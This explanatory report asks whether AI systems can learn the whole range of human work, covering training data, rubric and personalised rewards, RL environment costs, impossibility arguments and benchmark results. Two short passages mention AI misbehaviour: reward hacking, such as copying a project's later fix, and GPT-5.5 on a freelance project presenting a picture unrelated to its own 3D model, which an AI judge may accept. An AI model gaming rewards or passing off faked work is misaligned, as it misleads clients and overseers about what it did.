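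Developers collect much of the missing data by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while it records camera images and joint positions. Larger collections also use handheld devices that people operate without a robot. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist announced that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Earlier that year, the roboticist Ken Goldberg had estimated that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist's collection amounts to about 31 years, and at 10,000 hours a week the company would need nearly 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. The comparison is crude, because a robot may learn more from an hour of handling objects than a language model learns from an hour's worth of text, but the size of the gap explains why robot developers look for other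 sources.

Video of people at work is one source of training data for robots. In November 2025, Build AI released 10,000 hours of video from cameras worn by 2,153 factory workers. Filming people is cheaper than operating robots, but the model has to learn how a human hand's movements correspond to those of a robot's gripper, and the video doesn't record how much force the workers' hands apply.

Another approach is simulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time after a moderate scramble and 20% after the hardest. Robotics Center of Silicon Valley's *Custom Reinforcement Learning Environments for Robotics Research* now advertises simulated environments for tasks such as pouring and tool use from $5,000, with delivery in two to eight weeks. But whoever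 builds a simulation has to know how the objects behave. A rigid cube is fairly easy to model, while an abdomen with an enlarged spleen would require measurements of how living tissue responds to pressure, which developers lack.

Data from other tasks can also make up for some of the shortage. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on about 400 hours of demonstrations by mobile robots in homes, together with data from other robots and the web. The model could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not reliably. This is encouraging for household robots, but the tests did not involve caring for patients.

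### What inconsistent rewards teach

Even if developers recorded every consultation in the country, they might not know which ones went well. In April 2026 Bachman argued that this sets the limit of what AI can master, because consistent rewards require professionals to agree on what good work is. Without that agreement, he said, a model "essentially learns to produce the average". He thinks this explains why critics find AI writing mediocre. In his view, ratings by hired readers can raise it from a C to a B, but an A+ will be very hard to reach with current training. He is more hopeful about design, because it has accepted principles.

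This runs together two kinds of inconsistency. Suppose 60 of 100 editors prefer draft A to draft B. In the usual method, developers fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers, so that the chance of someone preferring A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. To match the 60%, A must score about 0.41 higher than B. RL then trains the writing model towards higher scores, so it learns to write like A. It doesn't learn a mixture of 60% A and 40% B, and it doesn't learn something in between. Bachman's model that is rewarded equally often for 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 3 learns nothing because the two answers are exactly tied. With any other split, disagreement mainly means that developers need more ratings. About 100 are enough to tell a 60% preference from a tie with reasonable confidence.

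His argument works better when people have stable tastes that conflict. Suppose half of all parents rate a frank explanation 9 out of 10 and a gentle one 3, while the other half do the reverse. Each style averages 6, so the model learns a bland compromise that everyone rates 7, although it is nobody's favourite. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one user prefers formal answers and another casual ones. A pooled reward scores both styles about the same and satisfies neither user.

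Even then, the problem is a lack of consistent rewards, which don't require a consensus. A single editor with settled tastes could supply them even if other editors disagreed. Developers have tried to make rewards more consistent by breaking a judgement into parts on which experts agree, or by learning a separate reward for each person.

### Training with written marking criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach in medicine. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, guided by a reference answer. A second model judged each attempt against the rubric. In one version, the reward was the total weight of the criteria the attempt met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

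Suppose a father asks about his child's fever. An invented rubric with the researchers' weights might be:

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how old the child is | Essential | 1.0 |
| Lists the signs that need urgent care | Essential | 1.0 |
| Acknowledges that he is worried | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 |

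An answer that meets every criterion except acknowledging his worry scores 3.2 / 3.9, or 0.82. A kind answer that only acknowledges the worry and avoids aspirin scores 0.41. Doctors who would disagree about which of two answers was better might easily agree on each of the five criteria.

To compare methods, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 medical conversations and tested it on another 1,000. The conversations came from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI built with 262 doctors.

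| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A judge gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, but the judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In these rubric runs, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. Rubrics clearly improved on a bare mark, but part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy checklists, because HealthBench also scores answers with doctors' rubrics. Training with rubrics in science also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% relative to the bare mark, which suggests the benefit isn't confined to checklists. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data.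 *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites other work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with verifiable rewards for closed ones beat either alone.

This is good evidence against the claim that models can learn only where a program can check the answer. It is weaker evidence against Bachman, who already expects models to master medicine. Someone or something also has to write a new rubric for each question, because a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than question-specific rubrics.

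Polanyi's problem also applies to rubrics, which can contain only what someone has put into words. Developers can avoid this by asking experts which of two answers is better without asking why. But a single choice gives much less information than ten criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that reward models trained on such choices can learn to favour superficial features such as length.

### Learning one person's preferences

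The second approach is to learn a separate reward for each person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends treating disagreement between raters as information about them, for example by sorting people into types and choosing questions that quickly reveal someone's type.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, gave each user a reward that combined a part shared by everyone with a personal part. They first tested the method on 60 artificial users with known, conflicting tastes. A single shared reward predicted 52% of choices, about as well as guessing, while the users' own rewards predicted 91%.

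With real people, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions. The researchers used two large collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. In one, Community Alignment, they studied 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part correctly predicted 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the starting reward model. Adding the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users with only five comparisons, fitting a personal part lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

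People may agree more about chatbot answers than Bachman's argument suggests, since the shared part also improved predictions for new users. But it still predicted a third of choices incorrectly. Some errors may reflect preferences too complicated for the method, and others inconsistent choices. When the researchers added a simple artificial preference to the second collection, PRISM, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so its users had supplied enough data to reveal a strong, simple preference. Eldagla and colleagues say this doesn't rule out weaker preferences or ones expressed differently.

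*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models' scores for personalised answers correlated only weakly with human ratings, at about 0.3, and that even trained human raters agreed only moderately. *PerSPL* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the limited feedback from each user, which it supplements with a shared pool of unrated answers. A personal reward is a sound reply to Bachman in principle, but it needs more data from each person, or better methods, before it works reliably on real disagreements.

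### Experts and practice environments

Developers pay experts by the hour to produce much of the missing data. In October 2025, Mercor said it had more than 30,000 experts and paid them over $1.5 million a day. The same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

Experts increasingly help to build RL environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people from AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter, report what developers pay for them. A copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, can support hundreds of exercises, each with a grader that scores the result. The prices vary widely:

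| Product | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One exercise with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software exercise | Up to $20,000 |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

At $150 an hour, $200 to $2,000 buys between one and 13 hours of an expert's time. Contracts often cost six or seven figures a quarter. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Companies can also train a model on their own exercises. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists training for o4-mini, a 2025 model, at $100 per hour.

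Software generates the cheapest exercises. Hugging Face's *Environments* lists a collection of 1,000 synthetic environments with 10,000 exercises. But a bad exercise can waste more money on computing than its low price saves. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses a price of $15 per million tokens of output and about 100,000 tokens per attempt, or $1.50 an attempt. If a model attempts an exercise 320 times during training, the computing costs $480. Mechanize expected attempts to become about five times longer within a year, which would raise this to $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers accept this argument for expensive ones.

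People in the trade told Barber and Denain that their main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model practising on an old programming project may find the engineers' later fix and copy it. Exercises also have to be the right difficulty, and several buyers wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Finding experts was reportedly easier than managing them and checking that they hadn't used a language model to write the exercises.

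### What practice for every occupation would cost

The cost to developers of buying practice for every kind of paid work is roughly the number of tasks, times the number of environments (exercises, each with its grader) per task, times the price of an environment. O\*NET's *Task Statements*, part of the US government's database of occupations, lists 18,838 tasks. The prices used here are Barber and Denain's.

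| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in O\*NET | 18,838 | 18,838 |
| Environments per task | 10 | 1,000 |
| Price per environment | $200 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$38 million** | **$38 billion** |

The high total is 1,000 times the low one. The price accounts for a factor of 10 and the number of environments per task for a factor of 100, so the number of environments affects the total most. It is also the least certain figure, because 10 and 1,000 are assumptions and no source gives the number a model needs. That number depends on how far practice on one task carries over to others. Each O\*NET task belongs to a single occupation, so the list counts similar work many times. Ten environments per task may be too many if a model that has learned to write a polite refusal for an insurer can also write one for a landlord, but 1,000 may be too few if it has to practise every variation separately.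 The cost of overcoming premise 4 therefore depends largely on premise 3.

A large developer could easily afford the low total. The high total is about twice what OpenAI will spend on computing for research and development in 2026, which Barber and Denain project at $19 billion, though several developers could share the cost by buying non-exclusive environments. Computing at $2,400 per environment would add about $450 million to the low total and $45 billion to the high one. Labour would also be a constraint. If each environment took five hours of expert time, the high estimate would require about 47,000 people working full time for a year.

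Both totals leave out some of the hardest cases. Many O\*NET tasks are physical, but the prices are for software. The list covers only paid work, and environments need replacing when the jobs change. The estimate also assumes that someone can grade every exercise. Before buying exercises in calming a frightened father, for example, a developer would have to decide which doctors' or parents' judgement to grade them by.

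## Attempts to prove that human behaviour cannot be learned

The estimated cost of practice for every occupation was based on the assumption that some finite number of exercises would be enough. According to a stronger version of the argument, human behaviour is too varied to be learned from any feasible amount of data, so the gaps would remain however much developers spent.

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that machines cannot learn human conversation, which they consider a necessary part of general intelligence. They said that dialogue varies as much as human culture and behaviour as a whole, so nobody could collect enough of it to train a machine to take part convincingly. People also leave much of what they mean unsaid, so even a complete transcript would omit some of it. Chatbots have since become convincing enough for millions of people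 to talk to them every day, which the argument gave no reason to expect. But Landgrebe and Smith were writing about every kind of dialogue, and they haven't changed their conclusion.

Variety alone doesn't determine how much data a learner needs. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits, yet a child who has practised a few hundred sums can add any of them, because the same short procedure works for every pair. A proof that human behaviour can't be learned has to show that no such procedures underlie the behaviour, or that no learner could find them in a reasonable time.

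### Learning from perfect data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to show that no learner could find a program that behaves even roughly like a person. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has advantages that real developers lack. She can sample as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, free of errors and bias. Each example pairs a situation, such as everything a father has just told the doctor, with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. Dr Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program whose behaviour comes close to a person's.

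The standard for success is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia's program *A* passes if

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the longest description of a situation. The fraction on the right is the score a program would get by choosing at random, and *ε*(*n*) is a small margin above it. If 50 of 1,000 possible replies would suit the frightened father, random choice succeeds 5% of the time. With a margin of one percentage point, a program that replied suitably 6% of the time would pass. Her method doesn't have to work every time either, as long as it has some small probability *δ*(*n*) of producing such a program. Both *ε* and *δ* may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*.

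According to Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, no tractable method solves this problem. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. If *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000. One that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. The theorem rules out growth like *n*² but doesn't show that the running time must grow as fast as 2^*n*, so it can't tell us how long a method would take for a situation of any particular length.

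They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human until someone tests it rigorously. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a tractable way of making and joining the pieces would be a tractable way of making the whole.

### How the proof works

The proof compares AI-by-Learning with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives pairs, each made up of a string of *n* zeros and ones and a yes-or-no answer, and must determine which of two cases holds. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program beats a coin flip by more than 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If *c* is 0.5 and *n* is 100, the advantage in the second case is at most 0.1 percentage points, and it shrinks extremely quickly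 as *n* grows.

Suppose a tractable method for AI-by-Learning existed. A puzzle solver could give it the puzzle's pairs as if they were situations and human responses, then test the resulting program on fresh pairs. If the method found a good program only 1% of the time, 500 runs would give a 99% chance of at least one success. If a good program were right only 51% of the time, a million fresh pairs would be enough to distinguish it from a coin flip. The solver would keep the best program from all the runs and answer "perfect" if it clearly beat a coin flip, or "chance" if it didn't. Each of these steps would be tractable, so a tractable method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

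But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues derive this from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. For example, it is easy to check that a hospital rota gives every nurse her days off, but it may be hard to find such a rota. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Hirahara's proof uses random steps, so the theorem has to assume that no tractable method solves NP-hard problems, even one that can make random choices and is occasionally wrong. Nobody has proved this assumption, but most computer scientists believe it.

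### Guerzhoy's objection

The proof's main weakness is what it counts as human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues explain *D* as the distribution of situations and human responses, meaning how often each pair occurs, but their proof lets *D* be any distribution that a program could sample from efficiently. The puzzle solver depends on the broader definition, because the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method that worked only on human behaviour would not help solve the puzzle, so the contradiction would disappear.

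The wider class includes distributions that are hard to learn by design. A program could pick a random password, scramble it with a one-way function (a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse), and present the scrambled version as the situation and the password as the behaviour. Nobody could learn to predict the password, however many such pairs the program produced. The theorem shows that any fast learner will fail on some distribution, perhaps one like this, but van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion requires that every fast learner will fail on the human one.

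Guerzhoy shows that nothing in the proof's mathematics is specific to people. If the proof were sound, a reader could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and prove that no program can learn to label them, which programs have done since 2012. A similar substitution would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

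The same error is easier to see in a simpler problem. SAT is the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that a list of conditions is satisfied. It is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves only two variables. Knowing that a particular list is a SAT problem is therefore not enough to show that it is hard. Proteins may be a natural example. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* argues that predicting how an arbitrary protein folds is intractable, but that evolution has kept only proteins that fold reliably. The programs that predict their shapes therefore work on "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean".

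Human behaviour may be a similar special case. Children learn languages, manners and trades from other people within a few years, and customs that children couldn't learn would have died out. This is a reason to expect human behaviour to have far more structure than an arbitrary distribution. It doesn't show that a computer can learn that behaviour, since children start with brains that evolution has shaped for the task.

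Van Rooij and colleagues allow only distributions that a program could sample from efficiently. Guerzhoy reports that they treat this restriction as significant, and replies that it still admits strings no human would ever produce. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that Dr Ingenia's idealised conditions guarantee that the real problem is at least as hard as hers. That doesn't follow, because although her perfect data make the task easier, arbitrary distributions make it harder. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, also treats the proof as flawed.

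One possible repair uses the fact that people can carry out almost any calculation with pen and paper, including scrambling a password. Some human behaviour would then be as hard to predict as the scrambled passwords. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become easy if the data include the person's written steps, and unnatural if they don't. No machine can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, but people can't either, so this failure wouldn't count against a machine's general intelligence. He adds that nearly every complicated calculation people perform probably already exists as computer code, which a model could learn from or run.

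A proof about human behaviour alone would face two further difficulties. First, it would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Second, complexity theory measures how hard a whole family of problems is, and a single target can have a trivial solution even when the family is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some efficient program behaves like a person. A "method" that ignored the data and always printed that program would solve the human case at once. Nobody knows how to write that program, but the theorem can't show that finding it must take too long.

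Existing systems also seem to meet the theorem's low standard. Text is a record of human behaviour, so predicting the next token from the words so far means predicting behaviour from part of the situation. By the scaling formula given earlier, the 2022 model Chinchilla gave the next token in a text a typical probability of about 14%, whereas random choice would give it less than one in ten thousand. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that such systems are still wrong in exponentially many situations, and success at one length of text can't refute a theorem about growth. But they also say that today's systems fail to meet even this low standard, and that claim needs evidence from tests.

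### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learner can't predict anything about cases it hasn't seen without assuming something about them. Researchers call these assumptions its inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorem makes the need for them precise. If every possible rule counts equally, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen cases. David Wolpert published the theorem's best-known version for machine learning in 1996.

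Suppose a doctor records whether each patient has each of three symptoms, which gives eight kinds of patient. A rule for diagnosing a disease assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. If a learner has seen the correct diagnosis for six of the eight kinds, four rules fit what it has seen. For each unseen kind, two of those rules give yes and two give no, so either prediction is right under two of the four. Averaged over all 256 rules, an expert, a neural network and a coin flip all score 50% on the unseen kinds.

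The result changes if the disease depends on the presence or absence of just one symptom, because only six rules are then possible. Three patients are enough to identify the right rule: one with no symptoms, one with only the first symptom and one with only the second. A learner that assumes a one-symptom rule can then diagnose the other five kinds of patient correctly, while a learner that makes no assumptions can still only guess.

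The theorem therefore matters little in a world where some rules are much more likely than others. Most of the 256 rules have no simple pattern, and real diseases rarely follow such rules. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which suit photographs because they are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related. He argues that whether learning from experience works at all depends on what our particular universe is like. So anyone who claims that it can't work for human behaviour needs evidence about human behaviour.

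The theorem also applies to people. Averaged over every possible rule, the doctor does no better than a coin flip, so the theorem can't show that she has an ability machines lack. It supports LeCun's view that no learner is universal, and it means more data can't always compensate for unsuitable assumptions. Guerzhoy concedes that researchers may never find the right assumptions for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

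### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) try to use evidence about human behaviour to defend the claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers can only carry out mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence because people and their surroundings are complex systems. They define complex systems as ones that evolve, depend on context, exchange energy with their surroundings and have no fixed set of possible states. In their view, faster computers wouldn't help, because there would still be no adequate model for them to run.

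The formal part of their argument is about ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one instance of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at many instances at once. One die thrown 10,000 times and 10,000 dice thrown once will both average about 3.5. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, the condition is that

(1/*T*) × ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* approaches E[*X*] as *T* grows,

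where the left side is the average over time in one instance and E[*X*] is the average over all possible instances. If a process isn't ergodic, what someone observes in one instance may depend on how it started and what has happened since.

They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2, or 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, of what she started with. Her typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, so she typically loses about 5% a round.

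The two averages differ widely after 100 rounds. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average across players is about $13,150, but someone with 50 wins and 50 losses finishes with 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 wins to finish ahead, and only about 14% of players get that many. A few very lucky players account for the high average.

The example shows that an average over many people can be a poor guide to what happens to any one of them, but not that the process is hard to learn. Someone who watched 400 rounds would see that the factors are always 1.5 and 0.6 and could estimate the chance of winning to within a few percentage points. She could then work out the typical loss, the average gain and the chance of finishing ahead, and would be unable to predict only the outcomes of individual rounds. Wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule that changes it is the same in every round. Landgrebe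 and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems and that its regularity doesn't carry over to them. The claim that human behaviour lacks such regularity must therefore rest on other evidence.

### From the gamble to training data

Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, and developers want a low average error on future cases too. Statistical theory guarantees that the two averages will be close, given enough examples, but only if the future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. They argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the future distribution always differs from the past one, and conclude that nobody can adequately sample human behaviour.

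The statistical guarantee does disappear when the distribution changes, and training data do go out of date, but a model may still do well without the guarantee. A child who has practised adding only numbers of up to ten digits has no statistical guarantee about numbers of eleven digits, yet she adds them correctly because the same procedure still works.

How much harm a change does depends on its size and on transfer, the subject of premise 3, which is how far the old skills apply to the new cases. Suppose a model gets 5% of this year's insurance claims wrong. Next year a tenth of the claims are of a new kind, and the model does as well as before on the rest. Its overall error rate will be 14.5% if it gets every new claim wrong and 4.5% if it gets every new claim right. We can't tell from non-ergodicity alone how much transfer to expect.

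People also learn from a finite past and then face a changed world. In early 2020, few doctors had seen a case of COVID-19. Doctors relied on what they knew about other lung infections and then learned from their first patients. So a mismatch between past experience and future cases doesn't make general intelligence impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people adapt in ways machines can't. In 2019 they described human adaptability as seemingly without limits and emphasised how speakers adjust their intentions as others respond. Machines do have difficulty with lasting learning, which gives this answer some support, but researchers are trying to solve this problem, and non-ergodicity doesn't show that they will fail.

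### Universal approximation and simulated physics

Supporters of AGI have offered two theoretical replies to the claim that no adequate model is possible. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved around 1990. A network with a single hidden layer computes

*g*(*x*) = *C* × *σ*(*A* × *x* + *b*),

where *A*, *b* and *C* contain its weights and *σ* is a fixed function applied to each number in the hidden layer. As long as *σ* is continuous and isn't a polynomial, a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as anyone wants. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it.

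Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They are right, so the reply doesn't prove that AGI is achievable. They also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded ranges, while life keeps producing situations outside any such range and may not involve a stable function at all. This objection is weaker, because the function can take the changing circumstances as an input. For example, whether an insurer will pay a claim depends on rules that change, but it may be close to a fixed function of the claim and the current rules.

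The other reply comes from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system, a principle that requires a quantum computer. The brain is a physical system. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system changes over a time *t* according to

*U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/*ħ*),

where *H* describes the system's energy and *ħ* is a constant of nature. If Deutsch is right, a computer could in principle calculate what a brain will do.

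Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, the principle is a conjecture, and they think modern physics doesn't support it. Second, using it would require *H*, the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and everything around the brain that affects it, and nobody could measure all that. Third, even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and couldn't predict an open environment.

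The second answer is convincing against any plan to build AGI by simulating a brain particle by particle. But the physical argument was meant to show only that a computer could in principle think. Landgrebe and Smith largely accept this. They hold that people are entirely physical, and they say they don't claim that a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. Instead, they claim that researchers cannot obtain the necessary model.

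Their third answer sets too high a standard. A perfect simulation of the doctor's brain could not predict how a pandemic will develop, but neither can the doctor. If the simulation could do everything she can, it would have human-level general intelligence by most definitions.

### Whether an imperfect model is enough

Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, makes two main criticisms of Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* The first is that they shift between saying that nobody now knows how to model complex systems and saying that nobody ever could. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine but say that AGI is mathematically impossible, and they cite the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually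 stop, and the proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that one can. The book contains no such proof about AGI. It often refers to "existing" or "known" mathematics, and it relies on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no sufficiently powerful new mathematics will appear. Rapaport replies that people before calculus couldn't have imagined it either.

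Rapaport also argues that a general intelligence doesn't need a perfect model of a brain or of the world. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport points out that human drivers don't have it, so a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people would be good enough. He argues that every model leaves something out, and that a person who tried to take everything into account couldn't act. Someone flying a hot-air balloon needs to know the temperature of the gas inside, but knowing the position of every atom would only distract her.

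Weather forecasting shows that partial models of complex systems can be useful. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith listed the global climate among the systems that can't be modelled mathematically. Forecasters can't say exactly when it will rain on a given street next month, but they can predict tomorrow's temperature well enough for farmers to act on it, and they can be confident that July in London will be warmer than January. Language models also predict probabilities, and Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* offers a theoretical account in which machine learning handles complex systems through probability. A model doesn't have to predict a person's exact next words if it can handle the likely ones.

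Rapaport's criticisms don't show that AGI is possible. At best, he says, Landgrebe and Smith show that statistical learning with neural networks won't be enough by itself, and he expected researchers to need other methods too, such as programs that reason with explicit rules. That conclusion would be a version of the claim that current methods can't reach AGI, and it needs evidence about where those methods fail. Landgrebe and Smith distrust high benchmark scores, the usual evidence of success, partly because test questions leak into training data.

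Rapaport also leaves open how far a model can differ from the world and still be useful. That depends on the job. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a machine that asks a routine question in response to an urgent cry for help. In a clinic, that mistake could kill someone, even if the machine handled thousands of other calls perfectly. Rapaport notes that people under pressure make the same mistake. The clinic would therefore need to know whether the machine makes it more often than a receptionist does.

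## How current systems perform across human work

The argument from fragmented data can be tested. If premises 3 and 4 are right, AI systems should do best at work that people have documented thoroughly and can score consistently, such as mathematics and programming, and should lag elsewhere. Three tests sample many kinds of work: the Remote Labor Index (freelance projects), GDPval (office tasks), and OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer).

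### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its designers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240. The selected projects include work in architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

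An AI system receives the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the work passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A second competent freelancer wouldn't always match the first, so humans would probably score below 100%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) reported a best automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 automated 38 of 240 projects, and a different sample of that size could easily have given a rate between about 11% and 21%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the current rate is probably higher.

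Part of the increase came from giving the systems more resources. At launch, each system could spend at most $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for up to 24 hours, and it had access to more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts.

Models' success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. They did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours.

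One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. A person who opened the 3D file would notice the mismatch, but an AI judge might not. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. Judging the work properly requires operating professional design software, which current AI models do badly. A developer who used this judge to give rewards in reinforcement learning would often reward faked work, so design lacks the reliable scoring that programming has.

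### Office tasks and computer use

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write the tasks. One task is to write a report advising a police chief on which rifles to buy. Expert graders compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the experts, and the win rate of OpenAI's models had risen from about 10% to 35% in a year.

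On GDPval, graders usually preferred GPT-5's software to that of professionals, but GPT-5 passed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval supplies the necessary background with each task, whereas many of the freelance projects require videos, 3D models or several files that must be consistent with each other. Even within GDPval, models seemed weaker in occupations that depend on long relationships or on guessing what a client really wants.

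OpenAI has since written an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gain is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how close the model is to an expert, and outsiders can't check an internal test.

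The same launch included reliability results from AA-AnalystAgent, a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. The new Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, this would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. The 62.5% figure would matter more to an office that needs the same calculation every week.

OSWorld tests whether a model can use ordinary software. In the original 2024 version, a model looked at screenshots of a desktop and used the mouse and keyboard for tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, and a program checked the result. People completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. On its successor, OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 72.9% and GPT-6 Astra 72.6% in September 2026, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. The two versions are different tests, so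 scores close to the old human score don't show that models have caught up with people.

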